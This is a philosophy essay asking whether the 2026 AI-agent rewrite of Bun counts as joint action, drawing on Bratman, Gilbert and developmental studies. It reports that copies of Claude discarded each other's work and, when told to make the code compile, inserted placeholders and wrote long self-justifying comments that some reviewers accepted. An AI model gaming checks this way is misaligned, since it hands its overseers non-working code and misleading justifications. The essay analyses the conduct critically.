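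Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) quotes Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace that month, as saying that its lack of reactions made it "impossible to sense what kind of shots it dislikes". Dreyfus would probably have said that Ace doesn't dislike any shots. A human player who kept losing points to topspin would be annoyed, and might ask a friend to help her practice against it. When Ace has a weakness like this, Sony's engineers have to notice it and want it fixed.

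## Did an engineer and fifty AI agents act together when they rewrote Bun?

Sony's engineers improve Ace, but they don't play table tennis with it. The engineer's part is harder to separate from the machine's when someone supervises AI agents throughout a job. In May 2026, agents supervised by Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, rewrote it in a different programming language. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Sumner says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days and that three engineers would have needed about a year. People often call such work collaboration with AI. Philosophers have several theories of what it takes for people to act together rather than just side by side, and these theories imply different answers in this case.

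### Eleven days in May

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free the computer's memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from freeing memory twice, using it after freeing it, or forgetting to free it. The new language, Rust, frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to copies of Anthropic's model Claude. The "fifty" therefore refers to loops rather than agents, and at the busiest times about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner set the aim and made the two largest decisions himself, which were to convert everything in one go and to keep the new code close to the old. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies.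 After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code, two looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

Sumner changed his instructions several times. About two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to disrupt each other's unsaved work with commands that shelve or discard changes, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with placeholders and wrote suspiciously long comments defending its workarounds. He added a rule that reviewers should reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within hours Claude stopped doing both. When all of Bun's tests passed,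 he checked that they were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the new code. It introduced 19 known faults, which the developers have since fixed.

Sumner is the only source for who decided what, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude. Simon Willison, a developer outside the company, found in July that Anthropic's coding tool already contained the Rust version. His finding confirms that the new code was good enough to use, but not how Sumner and the agents divided the work.

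### Walking beside a stranger

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside at the same pace. The three avoid bumping into each other, and each knows what the others are doing. Bratman argues that the two companions share an intention that neither shares with the stranger, and he builds this shared intention out of each person's ordinary intentions.

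Each companion must intend *that they walk*, not just intend to walk and expect the other to do the same. Each must also intend this to happen partly through the other's intention. A gangster who says "we're going for a drive" and puts his victim in the boot fails this condition. They must also intend their more detailed plans to fit together. If one means to drive to New York and the other means to take the train, they have to resolve the difference without one tricking the other on to the train. The table lists all seven of Bratman's conditions and applies them to each side of the Bun rewrite.

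| Each participant... | Sumner | The copies of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| intends that they do it together | Yes, if they are capable of doing it with him | Unclear: most worked on one file or one error at a time |
| intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Unclear: he relied on their work, but doesn't say whether he thought they had intentions | Unclear |
| intends their detailed plans to fit | Yes: he wrote rules to stop clashes | Doubtful: they disrupted each other's work until he stepped in |
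| is willing to help the other | Yes: he changed the workflows when the copies got stuck | Unclear: each had a fixed job |
| would give up the intention if the other did | Probably: he began with a week's test and didn't expect it to work | No evidence: they would have stopped because he had stopped the software |
| adjusts to what the other does, in pursuit of the joint aim | Yes: he read their output and changed their instructions | Partly: they adjusted to reviews and test results, but whether for the joint aim is unclear |
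| knows, openly, that all this is so | Partly | Partly: they had the guide, but reviewers couldn't see the writer's reasoning |

The placeholders bear on the first condition. Claude did what Sumner literally asked, since a program full of placeholders compiles, but such a program doesn't work. This suggests that Claude aimed to pass the current stage, not to rewrite Bun. However, human programmers also use placeholders to deal with one problem at a time. To test Claude's aim, an experimenter could tell some copies that nobody would work on the code after them. A copy that intended a working program should then write the missing functions, or at least report them.

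Sumner would probably have been just as happy with an automatic translator that had no intentions, but that doesn't mean the second condition fails. Two friends carrying a piano might prefer a crane, and they are still carrying it together. The second condition depends on the plan he actually had. That plan relied on the copies to work out how long each piece of memory would be in use, which often means working out what the code is for. He needed something like understanding from them, but whether he also needed intentions depends on whether Claude could have done this without any.

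Yao thinks that AI agents produce only a "functional illusion" of shared activity, in which the user believes the two share a plan while the agent follows a course that may not match what the user wants. His argument doesn't settle the matter, because he assumes, citing work from 2004, that current systems form no shared intentions. His warning is still useful, though Sumner seems to have needed it less than most users do, since he put two reviewers on every piece of code.

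Even if the copies fail some of Bratman's conditions, there may still have been a shared intention. Bratman claims only that his conditions are enough for one, and he allows that other arrangements might be too. He also limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as duets. It doesn't cover orchestras with conductors, and Sumner clearly had that kind of authority over the copies.

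Zhang and Varshney describe a theory by Laurence that covers groups with leaders. On a ship in a storm, the captain knows that the crew is heading for harbour. A sailor hauling a rope may not know the plan, but can defer to someone who does, and can explain the hauling by what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI system can defer in this way, because they think it only produces what somebody prompted. Yet the copies of Claude consulted a guide that recorded what Sumner and another copy had worked out, and they followed it when translating the code, which is much of what deferring does for a sailor. Anyone who denies that this was deference needs a reason beyond how the copies behaved.

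### Who could call it off

Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe each other. Suppose two friends are walking to the shops. One dawdles, the other tells her to hurry, and she apologises. Later she stops and announces that she is going no further. Her friend will feel that she can't just decide that, though he might not have minded if she had asked him first. Gilbert explains this by saying that the friends have a joint commitment. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and from then on they must act, as far as possible, like a single agent who intends to walk to the shops. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each owes it to the other to do their part, and each has the standing to demand that the other do theirs and to rebuke them if they don't.

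Bratman replies that some people act together without owing each other anything. In one of his examples, two fans of Ayn Rand sing together after each has said "no obligations". He thinks people who act together usually do have obligations, but ordinary moral ones that arise because they have given assurances or relied on each other. Gilbert could answer that the singers have made a side agreement to ignore their obligations. She also denies that the obligations are moral, so on her view two burglars owe it to each other to do their parts in a burglary that neither ought to commit. Butterfill (2025) argues that different kinds of shared intention need different theories, so Bratman and Gilbert may be explaining different things.

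Nobody would think that Sumner needed the agreement of 64 copies of Claude to stop the work, which counts strongly against a joint commitment. The copies could have agreed in advance that he might stop at any time, as one friend might warn the other that she may turn back, but only if they had been able to refuse. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that he gave them the chance. His rule about long comments sounds like a rebuke, but he gave it to the reviewers as an instruction about future code. His general policy was to fix the process that had produced bad code rather than the code itself.

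Gilbert requires less than Bratman in one respect. She thinks people can share an intention that none of them still has personally. Two hikers might agree to climb to the top of a hill, and then each secretly decide to turn back halfway. If asked how far they are going, they could still truthfully say they plan to reach the top. So a copy of Claude would need to be able to bind itself, but it would not need a personal intention to rewrite Bun.

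### Toddlers, robots and reliance

Both theories set demanding conditions for small children, who play together well before they could understand either theory. In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello had an adult stop partway through a shared activity. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult to start again. The three young chimpanzees in the study never did. Partly to make sense of such cases, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) build an account of joint action that starts with imaginary creatures that can only track the goals of each other's actions.

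Strasser, in *Artificial agents in the realm of social cognition*, wants to extend undemanding accounts of this kind from infants and animals to artificial agents. She and Eric Schwitzgebel have suggested that future language models might be junior participants in joint actions, somewhere between tools and full social partners (Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*). The copies of Claude could probably satisfy an account that required only keeping track of goals, because they could read what the others were working on. But the stranger on Fifth Avenue would satisfy it too. The toddlers tried to get their partner going again, which the stranger wouldn't do. An experimenter could test AI agents the same way by freezing one copy in the middle of a job and seeing whether another tried to get it going again or just worked around it.

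Experiments with people and machines have mostly measured the human side. John Michael and colleagues have proposed that people can feel committed because somebody seems to be relying on them, even without a promise. In 2019, Marcell Székely, Michael and others asked people to play a version of the video game Snake that became increasingly boring, with a partner they believed to be a humanoid robot. The participants kept playing longer when the robot seemed to have put effort into its part.

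In nine experiments published in 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play games in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit it. Participants expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human one, but cooperated with it less and exploited it more. Zhang and Varshney also cite work by Tschopp and colleagues suggesting that people mostly relate to AI systems as superiors to subordinates. So a person may feel some commitment to a machine, but less than they would to another person. None of these results shows whether the machine is committed to anything.

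### Partner, subordinate or tool

The rewrite was a shared action in Bratman's sense only if the copies had certain intentions, and Sumner's account can't show that they did. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), object to the word "collaboration" for other reasons. They say that it assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity and transparency may require us to distinguish real peers from fake ones. Their argument is partly about how we should talk about commercial products, and some of it would still apply even if a product passed Bratman's test.

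Sumner's phrase "1 engineer using Fable" describes the model, Claude Fable 5, as a tool. This fits how he worked, since the workflows were software that he changed and reran when the results were bad. But he also had to guard against Claude misinterpreting his instructions, which is a problem people have with assistants but not with simple tools.

Sumner's relationship with the agents is better explained as management. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* says that a coding agent doing a developer's task has *delegated* agency, because somebody holds a mandate over it, an authorisation they can withdraw. Sumner assigned the jobs and could stop the agents whenever he liked. This reading doesn't require shared intention, since a manager's staff may share a project's aim or only want their wages. The comparison is weakest on consent, because the agents, unlike employees, didn't accept the job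 and couldn't leave it.

On the last reading, the rewrite was a lopsided partnership in which only Sumner could owe anything. A parent and a toddler building a tower are partners of this sort, because the parent can let the toddler down, while the toddler isn't yet answerable for much. It is less clear that Sumner could let Claude down. If nothing matters to Claude, he owed it nothing, and his obligations were to Bun's users and his colleagues. In that case the rewrite was management or tool use, not a partnership. Defenders of this reading therefore need to show that Claude can be wronged, and evidence of good teamwork won't show that.

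### An aim for the asking

Adopting whatever aim it is given needn't prevent a system from having an intention of its own to share, since people often adopt an aim because somebody else proposed it. On Bratman's (2014) account, two people can share an intention to paint a house when one dislikes the colour and the other dislikes the mildew, and the account needn't exclude a painter who joined in only because a friend asked. Similarly, a barrister who defends whichever client comes to her first would have argued the other side if it had called first, but she still intends to win and shares that intention with her junior.

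The objection is stronger if it concerns how firmly the system holds the aim. The barrister won't change sides mid-trial because her opponent passes her a note. If a copy of Claude would drop its aim as soon as it read an instruction to do so, Sumner could hardly rely on sharing that aim. He says that the copy that wrote the code wanted it accepted, and the copy that reviewed it wanted to find faults. Both were the same model, so if these were intentions, they depended on the role each copy was assigned.

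The long comments defending workarounds were a small test of how well the reviewers kept to their role, since each comment was in effect an argument for accepting the code. Sumner had to add a rule telling the reviewers to reject such code, which suggests that some had been accepting these arguments.
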